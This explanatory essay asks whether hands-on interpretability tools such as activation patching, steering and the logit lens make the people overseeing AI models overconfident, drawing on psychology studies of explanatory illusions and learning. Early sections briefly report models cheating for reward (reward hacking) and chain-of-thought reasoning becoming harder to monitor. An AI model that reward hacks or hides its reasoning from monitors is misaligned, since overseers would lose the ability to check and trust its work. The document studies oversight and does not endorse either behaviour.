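# Can hands-on tinkering with model internals produce unwarranted confidence?

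## Model internals, the tools for handling them, and what counts as unwarranted confidence

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained model does by examining the numbers inside it. These numbers, called the model's internals, include the weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input, and the values the model computes anew for each input. Researchers usually study both by writing code, but interactive interpretability tools let a person click on an internal value, change it and immediately see what the model writes as a result. These tools are useful to people who must judge whether a model is safe to release or fit for a particular job, but handling a model this way may make them more confident than they should be about what it will and will not do.

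### From text to activations

A language model takes in text and computes how likely each small piece of text is to come next. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe a browser tool they built for people without a technical background. Their running example is the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in the city of", which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available model, completes with "Rome".

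The model first splits the sentence into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. "Colosseum" takes four. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a step called attention lets the vector at each position draw on vectors at earlier positions but not later ones, and a small neural network then processes the result. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the end of the sentence into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores. For a longer answer, the software adds that token to the text and runs the whole model again.

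### Reading, patching and steering

Reading an activation does not change the model's run. One common method, the logit lens, takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it into a ranked list of words, a step that normally happens only at the end. In the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the activation at "Tower" in layer 20. The list is an approximation, because later layers can overwrite the top word and information that the model goes on to use may not rank high. Another method measures how far an activation points in a direction that researchers have linked to a trait. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) scored a chatbot's activations this way for six traits, including toxicity and sycophancy, and showed the scores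 to the people chatting with it.

Activation patching changes a model's activations during a run. In PatchLens, the user runs the Eiffel Tower sentence, and the tool stores its activations. The user then runs the Colosseum sentence, and the model predicts "Rome". Next, the user drags the stored layer-20 activation from "Tower" onto the last fragment of "Colosseum" at the same layer, and the tool reruns the Colosseum sentence with only that vector replaced. The model now predicts "Paris", although the sentence is the same.

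To steer a model, researchers collect examples in which it shows some behaviour and examples in which it does not, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction. While the model writes, the tool adds this direction to its activations, multiplied by a strength that the user sets. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, notes that steering usually needs less data than retraining, takes little compute to run and does not change the weights. However, setting the strength too high can make the text worse.

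### Who the overseers are

An overseer is a person who must judge whether a model is safe or fit to use. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues describe this work as auditing models before release, monitoring them in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Much of this work has relied on a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

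Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for one of these properties. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes; for earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect the chain of thought to become harder to monitor as models scale, and they name activations as something else monitors can examine.

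Some developers already use model internals to detect misbehavior. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats at a task to earn its reward, and detectors that pick up the signal in real time. Such detectors run automatically, but someone still has to decide how far to trust them, and a natural way to judge is to experiment with the model's internals by hand.

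### The edge of a behaviour

Suppose an overseer has a steering direction labelled "refusal". She writes ten requests for help with fraud, turns up the steering strength, and finds that the model declines all ten. She concludes that the steered model refuses requests of this kind. This is a conclusion about a model boundary, the line between inputs on which a model behaves in a given way and inputs on which it does not. Because all ten prompts fell on one side of the boundary, she has learned little about where it is.

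Ten refusals are weak evidence that the steered model reliably refuses fraud requests. If it still answered one such request in ten, it would refuse all ten in a random sample about 35 per cent of the time. Her sample was also not random, since she wrote the prompts herself in one sitting, probably in similar words.

She could be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence:

- The tool works on these inputs.
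- I know why it works.
- I know where it stops working.

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, studied how models respond to questions about an image that the image cannot settle. For each model, they built a refusal direction from questions it had declined or answered on its own, then added that direction while the model processed 900 new questions. Refusals rose in all 21 combinations of three models and seven instruction arrangements, by between 1.1 and 15.1 percentage points. Where they also tested a random direction of the same size, it did not reliably increase refusals. This is good evidence that the refusal direction works, on average, on inputs like these.

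Knowing why an intervention changes the output is harder. Suresh and colleagues write that their result shows the direction can influence what a model writes, but not that the unmodified model uses that direction to decide. Patching has the same limit, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Copying the "Tower" activation into the Colosseum sentence shows that this activation is enough, in that setting, to produce "Paris". To test whether the model needs the activation, researchers corrupt it in a sentence the model completes correctly and check whether the completion is still correct.

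The two tests can give different results. If either of two components can do a job alone, spoiling one of them changes nothing, and a person who ran only that test would wrongly dismiss both. If the job needs both components, restoring only one changes nothing. A patch also picks up only what differs between the two sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country. The swap can reveal the parts of the model that deal with the person, but not the parts that make the answer a country.

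The averages in the image study obscure several weaknesses. Between 2.0 and 4.9 per cent of questions moved the wrong way, from a refusal to an answer. Without any added instruction, the refusal rate for subjective and philosophical questions rose by only 1.6 to 2.6 points. With the direction in place and no instruction to refuse, the three models declined roughly 22, 31 and 40 per cent of the questions, so each still answered most of what it should have declined. Someone who tried only a handful of questions could easily have seen several successes in a row.

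This unevenness is common in steering. Braun's review of earlier work describes directions that help on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one, on some inputs. They also become less effective when the prompts differ from those used to build them. In his own tests, on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, steering was more reliable when the individual examples used to build a direction pointed in similar directions. He suspects that many behaviours do not lie along a single straight line among the activations, so one direction fits them badly. Moving a slider does not show a user how well the direction fits or how reliably it works.

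Refusal may have several parts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions from eleven categories of refusal and finds that they differ, with refusals on safety grounds closer to one another than to refusals of requests that are too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of them nevertheless led to much the same trade-off, in which more refusals came with more refusals of harmless requests. The overseer therefore has to check both whether some fraud requests still get through and whether the model now refuses some innocent questions about banking. Ten fraudulent prompts cannot reveal the second problem, however carefully she words them.

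### Felt and tested understanding

Felt understanding is a person's own rating of how well they understand something. Tested understanding is how accurately they predict or explain it when their answers are checked against the facts. Lincroft and colleagues measured both in the people who tried their tool, using nine ratings of statements that began "I could explain" and thirteen multiple-choice questions on the same points. The two can also differ in ordinary life, as in what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency of people to think they can explain how a thing works in more detail than they can.

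A good way to test the overseer with her refusal direction would be to give her new requests, ask her what the steered model will do with each and how sure she is, and then run the model. A quiz on how language models work would be the wrong test, because she might pass it and still misjudge this model.

Her answers would also show whether her confidence is unwarranted, meaning higher than her accuracy justifies. An overseer who is 95 per cent sure of her predictions and right 95 per cent of the time is not overconfident, but one who is 60 per cent sure and right 40 per cent of the time is. A rise in confidence after an hour with a tool therefore does not by itself show overconfidence, because accuracy may have risen by as much or more.

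Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. About 80 per cent of the predictions that a well-calibrated overseer makes with 80 per cent confidence come true. Resolution is the ability to give higher confidence to correct judgements than to incorrect ones.

A person can have calibration without resolution, or the reverse. An overseer who knows that the steered model refuses four fraud requests in five could predict a refusal every time, with 80 per cent confidence. She would be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution, because she has no idea which requests will get through. A colleague who is 99 per cent confident when he is right and 90 per cent confident when he is wrong is badly overconfident, but his lower confidence still shows where he is wrong. Finding a model boundary requires resolution above all. Deciding whether to release the model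 also requires calibration, because the decision depends on how often things will go wrong.

### Two expectations

There are good reasons to expect that handling internals inflates confidence. A successful patch gives an immediate, vivid result that the user produced herself. It is a small experiment, but it supports only a narrow claim. Lincroft and colleagues point out that moving "Paris" into the Colosseum sentence does not establish that the information sits only in that spot, or that the same spot matters for another pair of sentences. Researchers deal with this by repeating the patch across many layers, positions and prompts. Someone who tries only one pair of sentences sees "Rome" turn into "Paris" but can't tell from that result how far it generalizes.

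It is just as reasonable to expect that working with a model's internals will reduce unwarranted confidence. Someone who has only chatted with a model may have a simple picture of it, and its internals are full of things that don't fit that picture. For example, the activation that produced "Paris" had "France" at the top of its list, and many patches have no effect. Before they built PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop in which thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens on a smaller model. Afterwards, confidence in explaining how a language model produces text had risen for some students and fallen for others. Those who became less confident had been the most confident at the start. One of them wrote, "I am now more aware of how confused I am". In a randomised study of 246 people, Karny and colleagues likewise found that a display of activations helped to reduce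 overconfidence.

Neither result settles whether hands-on tinkering produces unwarranted confidence. Lincroft and colleagues interpret the falls in confidence as a healthy correction because the same students were making competent observations. That may be right, but the most confident people in any group have the most room to fall, and a workshop of thirteen with no test of knowledge cannot distinguish correction from discouragement. The students and the chatbot users also only read activations. They did not patch or steer, so they never experienced making a model do what they wanted, which is the part of tinkering most likely to inflate confidence.

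Whether a user meets any surprises depends a good deal on who picks the examples. In the guided part of PatchLens, the designers checked every prompt beforehand to make sure it gives an interpretable result, so learners first see each technique in a case where it clearly works. This makes sense for teaching, because a beginner cannot tell an informative failure from a broken tool. But it also removes most of the failures that might teach a beginner where the technique stops working.

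## Household devices: rating one's understanding before and after explaining

Some of the philosophy students who tried the logit lens became less sure that they could explain how a language model produces text. Psychologists have found a similar effect with zippers, sewing machines and toilets. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, write out an explanation, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, and they named the effect the illusion of explanatory depth.

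None of the participants in the device experiments looked at an AI model, although other researchers later used the same procedure on explanations of AI decisions. The experiments are still a good place to start because they distinguish seeing the parts from knowing how they work, which are easy to confuse when inspecting a model's internals.

### Five ratings of one device

Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7. According to Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the training showed them what a person with a low (1), middling (4) or high (7) understanding of a crossbow would say about how it works. A person could shoot a crossbow well without being able to give the detailed account of its mechanism that a 7 stood for.

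Participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, such as a can opener and a zipper. Gaviria and Corredor (2024) report in *Understanding, fast and shallow* that participants next wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these items, showing how each step led to the next. They then rated their understanding again.

Participants then answered a diagnostic question, which a person can answer correctly only by knowing the mechanism. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) repeated the procedure with a zipper and a manual air pump in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*. For the pump, they asked how pulling the handle makes air enter the chamber. After answering, participants rated their understanding a third time. They then read a short expert explanation and used it to judge how much they had known beforehand. Their fifth and last rating was of how well they understood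 the device after reading the explanation.

Ylikoski (2009) writes in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that participants' ratings of their prior knowledge dropped strongly each time they reconsidered them, and that participants were often shocked at how little they knew. Gaviria and Corredor cite an estimate, which other researchers calculated from two of the original studies, that the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.49), a measure of how widely ratings spread. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average after the fall would be lower than about 69 per cent of the first ratings.

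Rozenblit and Keil also had people rate their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, stories such as film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta. Ratings dropped much less for facts and stories than for devices, and did not drop for procedures. This is their main evidence that the illusion is more than ordinary overconfidence, since a person who overrates everything should overrate her knowledge of capitals too. People also showed the illusion for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, though perhaps slightly less than for devices.

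The written explanation, the diagnostic question and the expert text all confront participants with facts, but participants still rate their own understanding. The drop in ratings therefore shows that people change their minds about how well they understand the devices, but it gives only indirect evidence that the new rating is the accurate one.

### Why people overrate mechanisms

Ylikoski describes the four causes of this overconfidence that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. All four could also apply to an overseer whose screen lists a model's features, which are directions in its activations that researchers have given labels such as "fraud" or "apology". This is an inference, since the evidence comes from studies of devices.

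People can figure out a lot about a bicycle while looking at it, and they mistake this for knowledge they would have without looking. Similarly, someone overseeing a model can see on her screen that the "fraud" feature was active just before the model refused a request, and she may not notice that she couldn't have predicted this without the screen.

People also confuse levels of explanation. Someone explaining a car can say that the brakes slow it down, and that moment of insight can make her feel that she also understands how the brake lines, the pads and their parts work. Similarly, an overseer who learns that a feature labelled "fraud" usually precedes a refusal may feel that she knows how the model recognises fraud, when she only has a name for the part.

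A third difficulty is that it is often unclear when an explanation is complete. People who try to recall the capital of Peru find out at once whether they can, but they can't check their understanding of a zipper as quickly, because they don't know in advance what a complete explanation would contain. Similarly, someone who lists the features behind a model's refusal has no clear point at which the list explains it.

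Finally, people seldom have to explain how something works, so they have few failed explanations to learn from. An overseer could click through a model's features for weeks without ever writing down how the features produce an answer and having someone check the explanation.

Later researchers have also proposed social causes for the illusion, but its causes remain unsettled. Wilson describes experiments in which people rated their own understanding of made-up phenomena more highly when they were told that scientists understood the phenomena. An overseer who reads a research team's labels could likewise mistake the team's understanding for her own. Gaviria and Corredor first found that people overrate themselves more on topics they think they ought to know about. When they tested this again on 255 students, neither the social desirability of the knowledge nor an extra memory task during the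 ratings had a direct effect on the illusion.

Professional training does not clearly protect people from overestimating their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday matters such as how WiFi works. If the same holds for people who oversee AI models, they will overestimate their ability to explain those models.

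### The same device, whole and in pieces

If people mistake seeing a thing's parts for understanding how it works, then opening it up should make them more confident that they understand it. Rozenblit and Keil found some support for this. People initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a higher ratio of visible to hidden parts.

However, devices with mostly visible parts also tend to have fewer parts. A bicycle is fairly simple and its whole mechanism is visible, while a television has many parts and hides nearly all of them. People may have rated their understanding of bicycles higher because bicycles are easier to understand. Zemla and Corral (2024) point out this confound in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* and remove it by showing the same devices in two ways.

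In one study, 329 students rated how well they understood how each of 41 devices works, on a scale from 1 to 7. One group saw the devices whole. The other saw them opened up, with the car's bonnet raised, for example, and the stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for opened ones. Ratings were higher for the whole version of 40 of the 41 devices, and there was almost no difference for the remaining one, a spray bottle.

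This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlation about how opening a device affects a person's confidence, because Zemla and Corral assigned students to the groups at random and a stapler is equally complicated in both pictures. The pictures were a weakness. They came from internet searches, and some showed the parts in neat rows and others in a heap, which might have made some opened devices look more confusing than they are.

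The experiment did not test how well either group could explain a stapler, so it cannot establish that the students who saw the parts judged their own understanding more accurately. Both average ratings may have been too high, or the lower one may have been too low. Seeing a picture of the six pieces could even have made a student's calibration worse, if it helped her explain the stapler better while making her think she understood it less.

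### Knowing what a thing is for

Zemla and Corral explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of understanding. Functional understanding is knowing what a device does and how to operate it, while mechanistic understanding is knowing how its parts interact to produce that result. Everyday English uses the same words for both. Someone struggling to pair a phone with a wireless speaker may ask "How does this work?", but an answer about radio waves wouldn't help. Zemla and Corral argue that students judged partly how well they could use a pen when they saw it whole, and how well they knew its mechanism when they saw it in pieces.

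Zemla and Corral acknowledge a simpler explanation. The students may have been thinking about mechanisms all along, and sensibly lowered their ratings after seeing parts they did not recognise.

Zemla and Corral ran a second experiment, with 381 students and no pictures, to separate the two accounts. Alongside each device, some students judged whether a statement about a mechanism was true, such as "scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound." Others judged statements about purposes, such as "people use alarm clocks to wake up on time." The statements were unrelated to the 41 devices, and students weren't told whether their answers were right. A control group only rated the devices. Average ratings were 4.84 after statements about mechanisms, 5.10 after statements about purposes, and 5.11 in the control group.

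So getting people to think about mechanisms can lower their ratings even when they learn nothing about the device. The control group matched the group thinking about purposes, which fits the idea that people judge function by default, although Zemla and Corral warn against concluding much from the absence of a difference. The effect was about a quarter of a point, compared with more than a full point with the pictures. These sizes are hard to compare directly because unrelated statements are a much weaker prompt than a dismantled stapler. Even so, much of the drop with the pictures could have a simpler explanation, which is that students saw unfamiliar parts and reconsidered their ratings.

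The statements about mechanisms were also harder, and a run of hard questions might lower anyone's confidence. However, Zemla and Corral found that devices whose ratings fell more when opened also tended to show larger drops after the mechanism statements. The correlation was modest, at 0.32, and the two sets of ratings came from different groups of students.

The wording of the question also affects the ratings. In *Missing the trees for the forest* (2010), Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla asked some people how well they understood how a ballpoint pen works, and others how well they understood how its parts enable it to work. People asked about the parts gave lower first ratings, and their ratings changed less after they tried to explain. Mentioning the parts seems to have been enough to show people which kind of understanding they were meant to judge.

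Another of their experiments fits less well. Before the usual procedure, participants explained either why or how they did things such as driving a car or getting dressed. Thinking about "how" should have made them think about mechanisms and lowered their first ratings. The task changed the size of the illusion but did not change the first ratings. Zemla and Corral suggest that people describing how they drive are describing a procedure, without thinking about how the car works. They also suggest that the initial training had already made clear that the ratings were about mechanisms. That second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the results of Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, whose participants all went through the original training and were still affected by clearer wording.

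The distinction between function and mechanism makes it hard to predict from the opened stapler how people will respond to model internals. A dismantled stapler shows people springs and plates they have never had to name, whereas a list of features gives every part a familiar word, usually for what the part responds to or what it is for. An overseer reading "fraud" and "refusal" could therefore still be judging her understanding of function, even while looking at the internals. Raw activations might make her less confident in her understanding, as the loose pieces did for the students, but labelled ones might not. Zemla and Corral similarly suggest that their own pictures may have led people to think about each part's function instead of how the parts work together.

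### What else could lower the second rating

People's second ratings may be lower because of regression to the mean rather than because they discovered gaps in their knowledge. Extreme scores tend to move towards the average on a second measurement because chance helped to make them extreme. As Wilson describes, someone who first answers 7 may have overshot. But people who carelessly answer 1 or 2 should move up for the same reason, so regression alone leaves the average of a whole group roughly unchanged. It lowers an average only when researchers select people or items with high first ratings.

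In the three experiments in the table below, average first ratings were between 3.5 and 4.1, close to the middle of the scale, and still fell. Wilson also ran a second session a week later, in which explaining lowered ratings again, by more than it had the first time. This would not happen if explaining only corrected wild guesses once. Regression to the mean is a more serious problem when a study reports that the most confident people's ratings fell the most, as in the workshop with philosophy students, because chance alone could produce that pattern.

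It is harder to rule out that people read the scale differently the second time. Someone might rate her understanding of a zipper 5 while thinking about using one, then 3 after having to explain step by step how it works. She may have changed what she means by "understand" without changing her opinion of herself. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this on 83 students. Half gave their first ratings on their general understanding of each object, as in the original study, and half on their understanding of its physical and mechanical workings. The clearer instructions shrank the drop considerably, by a Cohen's d of 0.60. The drop disappeared for the air pump and became smaller for the zipper.

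Silk-Eglit and Kurtz conclude that much of the illusion arises because people interpret the question differently before and after explaining. This weakens the claim that people are deluded about mechanisms in particular. But if an overseer reports that she understands how a model refuses while thinking only of what the refusal feature does, her report is still misleading, whether or not a psychologist would call it an illusion.

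Participants might also lower their ratings out of politeness. In conversation, people rarely ask the same question twice unless something was wrong with the first answer, so a participant might think she is expected to give a lower rating the second time. To measure the effect of repetition alone, researchers need people who rate their understanding twice without explaining anything.

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) ran three online experiments in which participants rated their understanding of six items, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. In two of the experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item. The third experiment replaced most of the devices with natural phenomena and economic questions, such as how snow forms and how trade with China affects Americans.

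| Experiment | What was rated | First rating | Second rating | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, no control group | Item just explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| | The other five items | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| Devices | Item just explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| | The other five items | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| | All six, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Mixed topics | Item just explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
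| | The other five items | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| | All six, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

People's ratings of their knowledge of zippers fell even after they copied a paragraph about a bedroom, which gave them no reason to doubt that knowledge. In the second experiment, this fall was about half as large as the fall after explaining. In the third, ratings of the item people had just explained fell by only 0.06 points more than ratings in the control group. A researcher who measured only that item, as the original procedure does, and had no control group could have mistaken the effect of asking for ratings twice for an illusion.

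Repetition does not account for the whole fall in ratings. Ratings fell further after explaining than after copying, although for the explained device the difference only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test. In both experiments the control group also ended up larger than the explanation group, probably because more people gave up when they had to write an explanation, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Meyers and colleagues note that most earlier studies with control groups found no fall in ratings when people did not write an explanation. In one of these, by Fernbach and colleagues (2013), people who explained how a political policy would work lowered their ratings, while people who listed reasons for the policy did not.

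The layout of the task may have contributed to the difference. Wilson objects that Meyers and colleagues put all the second ratings on one page, which encourages people to compare items. In the original procedure, participants rated a single item right after explaining it.

Meyers and colleagues also have evidence against the other two alternatives. From the second experiment on, they told people before both ratings that understanding meant being able to state how each step causes the next. Ratings still fell, so a changed reading of the scale cannot fully explain the drop. As for politeness, people who explained how a speedometer works rated their understanding of speedometers slightly higher afterwards, but lowered their ratings of everything else. The same happened with snow. People who were only trying to give the researchers the answer they seemed to want would have had little reason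 to rate themselves this way.

### Explaining a zipper and doubting a helicopter

The most surprising result in the table is that ratings also fell for items people had not explained. Trying to explain a zipper lowered people's ratings of how well they understood helicopters, and in the third experiment, explaining one topic lowered ratings for very different ones. Wilson found the same using a different set-up. People explained six devices and re-rated twelve, and their ratings fell even further for the devices they had not explained than for those they had.

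This is hard to reconcile with the usual account, in which people write an explanation, find the gaps in it and correct their opinion of how well they understand that device. Writing about a zipper shouldn't reveal gaps in someone's knowledge of helicopters. Meyers and colleagues consider two possibilities. People may have a separate illusion about each thing, and a failure with one may lead them to doubt the rest. Or explanations may not be special, and the illusion may be ordinary overconfidence that any failure can reduce. The second possibility would fit an unpublished study by Roeder and Nelson (2015), in which explaining how to boil an egg also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of other things, even though people are supposed to judge their knowledge of procedures well.

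Either way, the finding means that a fall in confidence is of limited use to an overseer. If she tries to write out how a model refuses fraud requests, gets stuck, and becomes less sure about everything the model does, her overall calibration may improve. But her resolution, or how well her confidence separates her right predictions from her wrong ones, may not, because she now doubts the right ones as much as the wrong ones.

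These experiments also do not show how long such doubt lasts. Meyers and colleagues suspect that it fades quickly. They note that their participants lowered ratings they had already given, so it is unclear whether people would be more modest about something they first encountered afterwards.

### Do experts have the same illusion?

Ylikoski argues that scientists are prone to the illusion too. He treats understanding as an ability, which a person shows by controlling a thing, predicting what it will do, or explaining what would have happened under different conditions. The feeling of understanding usually accompanies this ability but can occur without it. The feeling is useful because it signals when to stop looking for more information, but people stop too soon if it comes too early.

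On this view, making a model do what one wants shows some understanding, and being able to do so across a wider range of situations shows deeper understanding.

He gives several reasons why researchers may be worse off than the people who explained zippers. Scientific journals have detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, and researchers have to rely on colleagues whose work they cannot judge. They also have no expert text to compare their own explanations with. Nobody can give an overseer a correct account of how a large language model comes to refuse a request, so she cannot compare herself with an expert, as people did in the original procedure. She can, however, run the model on a new request and see whether she was right.

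Keil returned to the subject with two colleagues in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026). They argue that scientists nearly always believe they understand more than they do, and they list nine forms of this mistake. In one, people believe they understand the cause of something because they have a model or procedure that predicts it well. Their example is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most probable but gave a wrong explanation for the result. His explanation would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem, but getting the original version right could not have exposed the error.

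Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replied in September that the charge is too broad. He argues that every explanation leaves something out, and if that were enough to make it an illusion, all scientists would have illusions all the time and the word would be useless. He would reserve "illusion" for cases such as scientists who ignore evidence against their explanation or do not realise how limited its scope is.

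Heck's narrower definition of an illusion is more useful for judging overseers. Nobody has a complete account of a large model, and an overseer is under an illusion only if she believes that her account also covers requests she hasn't tried. Shiffrin and colleagues have the stronger argument on a different point, that even careful people can miss a wrong explanation when its predictions are good. Heck accepts that fitting the existing data is not enough. He recommends stating where an explanation is supposed to hold, making predictions precise enough to fail, and recording them before seeing the results. Newton's account of the dice would have failed that test on the first new version of the problem.

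## Lectures, animations and videos: when ease is taken for learning

The device experiments measured beliefs people already held, and most did not test what people knew. In experiments on teaching, researchers usually show people something new, ask how well they have learned it, and then test them, so they can compare people's own estimates with their test results.

### How ease becomes confidence

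Processing fluency is how easy something feels to take in. A student who follows a lecture without effort attributes the ease to knowing the material and becomes confident that she will remember it. According to the National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994), people may think a feeling of comprehension directly reflects how much they know, when it is often an inference.

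People are often right to infer learning from ease, because they usually find material easier when they know it well. The psychologist Robert Bjork, in *Assessing Our Own Competence* (1999), accepts that quick, accurate answers today are generally a useful guide to later performance. The inference fails when something other than knowledge makes the material easy.

Amber Witherby, a psychologist who studies how people judge their own learning, writes in the Psychonomic Society's *Avoiding illusions of learning* that students often prepare for an exam by copying out their notes. The material comes easily because it is right in front of them, and they are then surprised by a poor grade. Witherby adds that people judge their learning more accurately after a delay, since everything feels familiar just after studying. If the same is true of interpretability tools, an overseer will judge her understanding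 of a model less accurately right after using the tool than she would later.

### A fluent lecturer and a halting one

In *Appearances can be deceiving* (2013), Carpenter and colleagues tested the effect of a lecturer's manner on about 35 people in each condition. A fluent lecturer made people think they had learned more, but they had not.

Witherby describes a similar experiment by Northern and colleagues (2023). Participants watched one of two versions of a lecture with identical content, took notes and then sat a test. In the fluent version, the lecturer stood straight, made eye contact and spoke with enthusiasm. In the other, the lecturer hunched over a podium, avoided eye contact and read from notes. The lecturer's manner did not affect test scores or the quantity or quality of notes, but participants who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues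 report the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

Both groups learned equally well but judged their learning differently, so at least one group must have misjudged itself. Equal scores alone do not show which. The fluent lecturer may have made people overconfident, or the halting one may have made them doubt what they had learned.

Other kinds of ease have weaker effects. Much of the early research varied simple features such as a text's font. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* (2016) argues that such contrived differences are unlikely to harm how students really study, and recommends research on realistic ones, such as the lecturer's manner.

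Videos do not always mislead people. Krebs and colleagues (2024), in *Does watching an explainer video help learning with subsequent text?*, gave 133 German students either a video or its written script before a further text. The video made the content seem less difficult, as expected, but the results went against the idea that this ease creates an illusion of understanding. In an earlier experiment by Kulgemeyer, Hörnlein and Sterzing (2022), people who watched a physics video learned as well as those who read a written explanation, and both groups were equally convinced that they had understood. An easy-to-use interpretability tool will therefore not necessarily make its users overconfident.

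### A moving picture of a toilet tank

Animation can do more harm than a good lecturer, because it can reduce learning while making people feel they have learned more. Paik (2010), in *Learning with animation and the illusion of understanding*, showed 65 undergraduates a three-and-a-half-minute presentation on how a toilet tank flushes. He made four versions, with or without moving parts and with or without highlighting. The students then took a retention test of what they remembered and a transfer test of whether they could apply it to new problems.

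Highlighting improved scores on both tests, while motion lowered scores on the transfer test. Yet compared with students who saw still images, those who saw the parts move found the content less difficult and were more optimistic about how much they had learned. They were also worse at picturing the mechanism, and their self-assessments were less accurate.

One plausible reason is that the animation showed them the motion, so they didn't have to imagine it. A student looking at a still picture has to work out how the parts move, and if she can't, she notices. Similarly, an overseer who sees a steered model's answer as soon as she moves a slider never has to predict it.

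*Should Multimedia Instruction be Easier to Understand?* (Paik, 2012) reports that less proficient learners believed they had learned more from an animation than from still images, although they did worse on the transfer test. That test is the more relevant one for overseers, who have to predict how a model will respond to requests they have not tried. The experiment was double-blind and kept the narration and pacing the same across versions, but it covered one device and had only about 16 students per version.

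### Watching a skill twenty times

Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, studied people who watch a skill without practising it. They asked 1,003 people online how likely they were to succeed at pulling a tablecloth out from under a set of dishes on their first attempt. Before answering, some watched a clip of the trick once and others watched it 20 times. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 3.12 after one viewing and 3.91 after 20. Reading instructions for a minute instead of five seconds made no significant difference.

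In three further experiments, Kardas and O'Brien compared people's predicted performance of a skill with actual performance. In the darts experiment, one group predicted a score and another group threw. In the other two, on moonwalking and a tracing game with reversed controls, the same people made predictions and tried the skill. Online raters scored videos of the moonwalks.

| Skill | Predicted, after 1 viewing | Predicted, after 20 | Actual, after 1 viewing | Actual, after 20 |
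|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dart (0 to 100 points) | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Moonwalk (rated 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing game (0 to 100 per cent) | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

The extra viewings raised people's predictions for all three skills but did not improve their performance. After trying the moonwalk, 58 per cent of those who had watched it 20 times said they had done worse than they predicted, compared with 32 per cent of those who had watched it once.

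Kardas and O'Brien found that repetition alone was not enough to produce this effect, so fluency, the ease of taking in a repeated video, may not fully explain it. They showed 400 people the tablecloth clip, but cropped out the performer for half of them, leaving only the table and dishes. People who saw the full clip 20 times thought they had learned more than people who saw it once. With the cropped clip, the number of viewings made no significant difference.

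Kardas and O'Brien conclude that people watching a performer feel they are learning when they can follow the steps. A display that shows a model's computation layer by layer may have the same effect. It could make an overseer more confident than the output alone would, even if it doesn't help her predict the next output.

### Holding the pins

Tinkering with a model is hands-on, unlike watching a video, and Kardas and O'Brien also tested how a little hands-on experience affects people who have only watched. At a science museum in Chicago, 145 visitors watched a clip of someone juggling three bowling pins 20 times and rated how much they had learned from it. For the next minute, some wrote out how the juggler did it, some read the pins' weight and measurements, and some held the pins without juggling them. They then rated their learning again.

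Among visitors who held the pins, the average rating fell from 3.06 to 2.23 on a seven-point scale. It did not change significantly among those who wrote an explanation (2.74 to 2.69) or those who read the measurements (2.92 to 2.79). Writing an explanation lowered people's confidence about zippers but not about juggling, which is a procedure. This is consistent with Rozenblit and Keil's finding that explaining procedures did not lower people's ratings.

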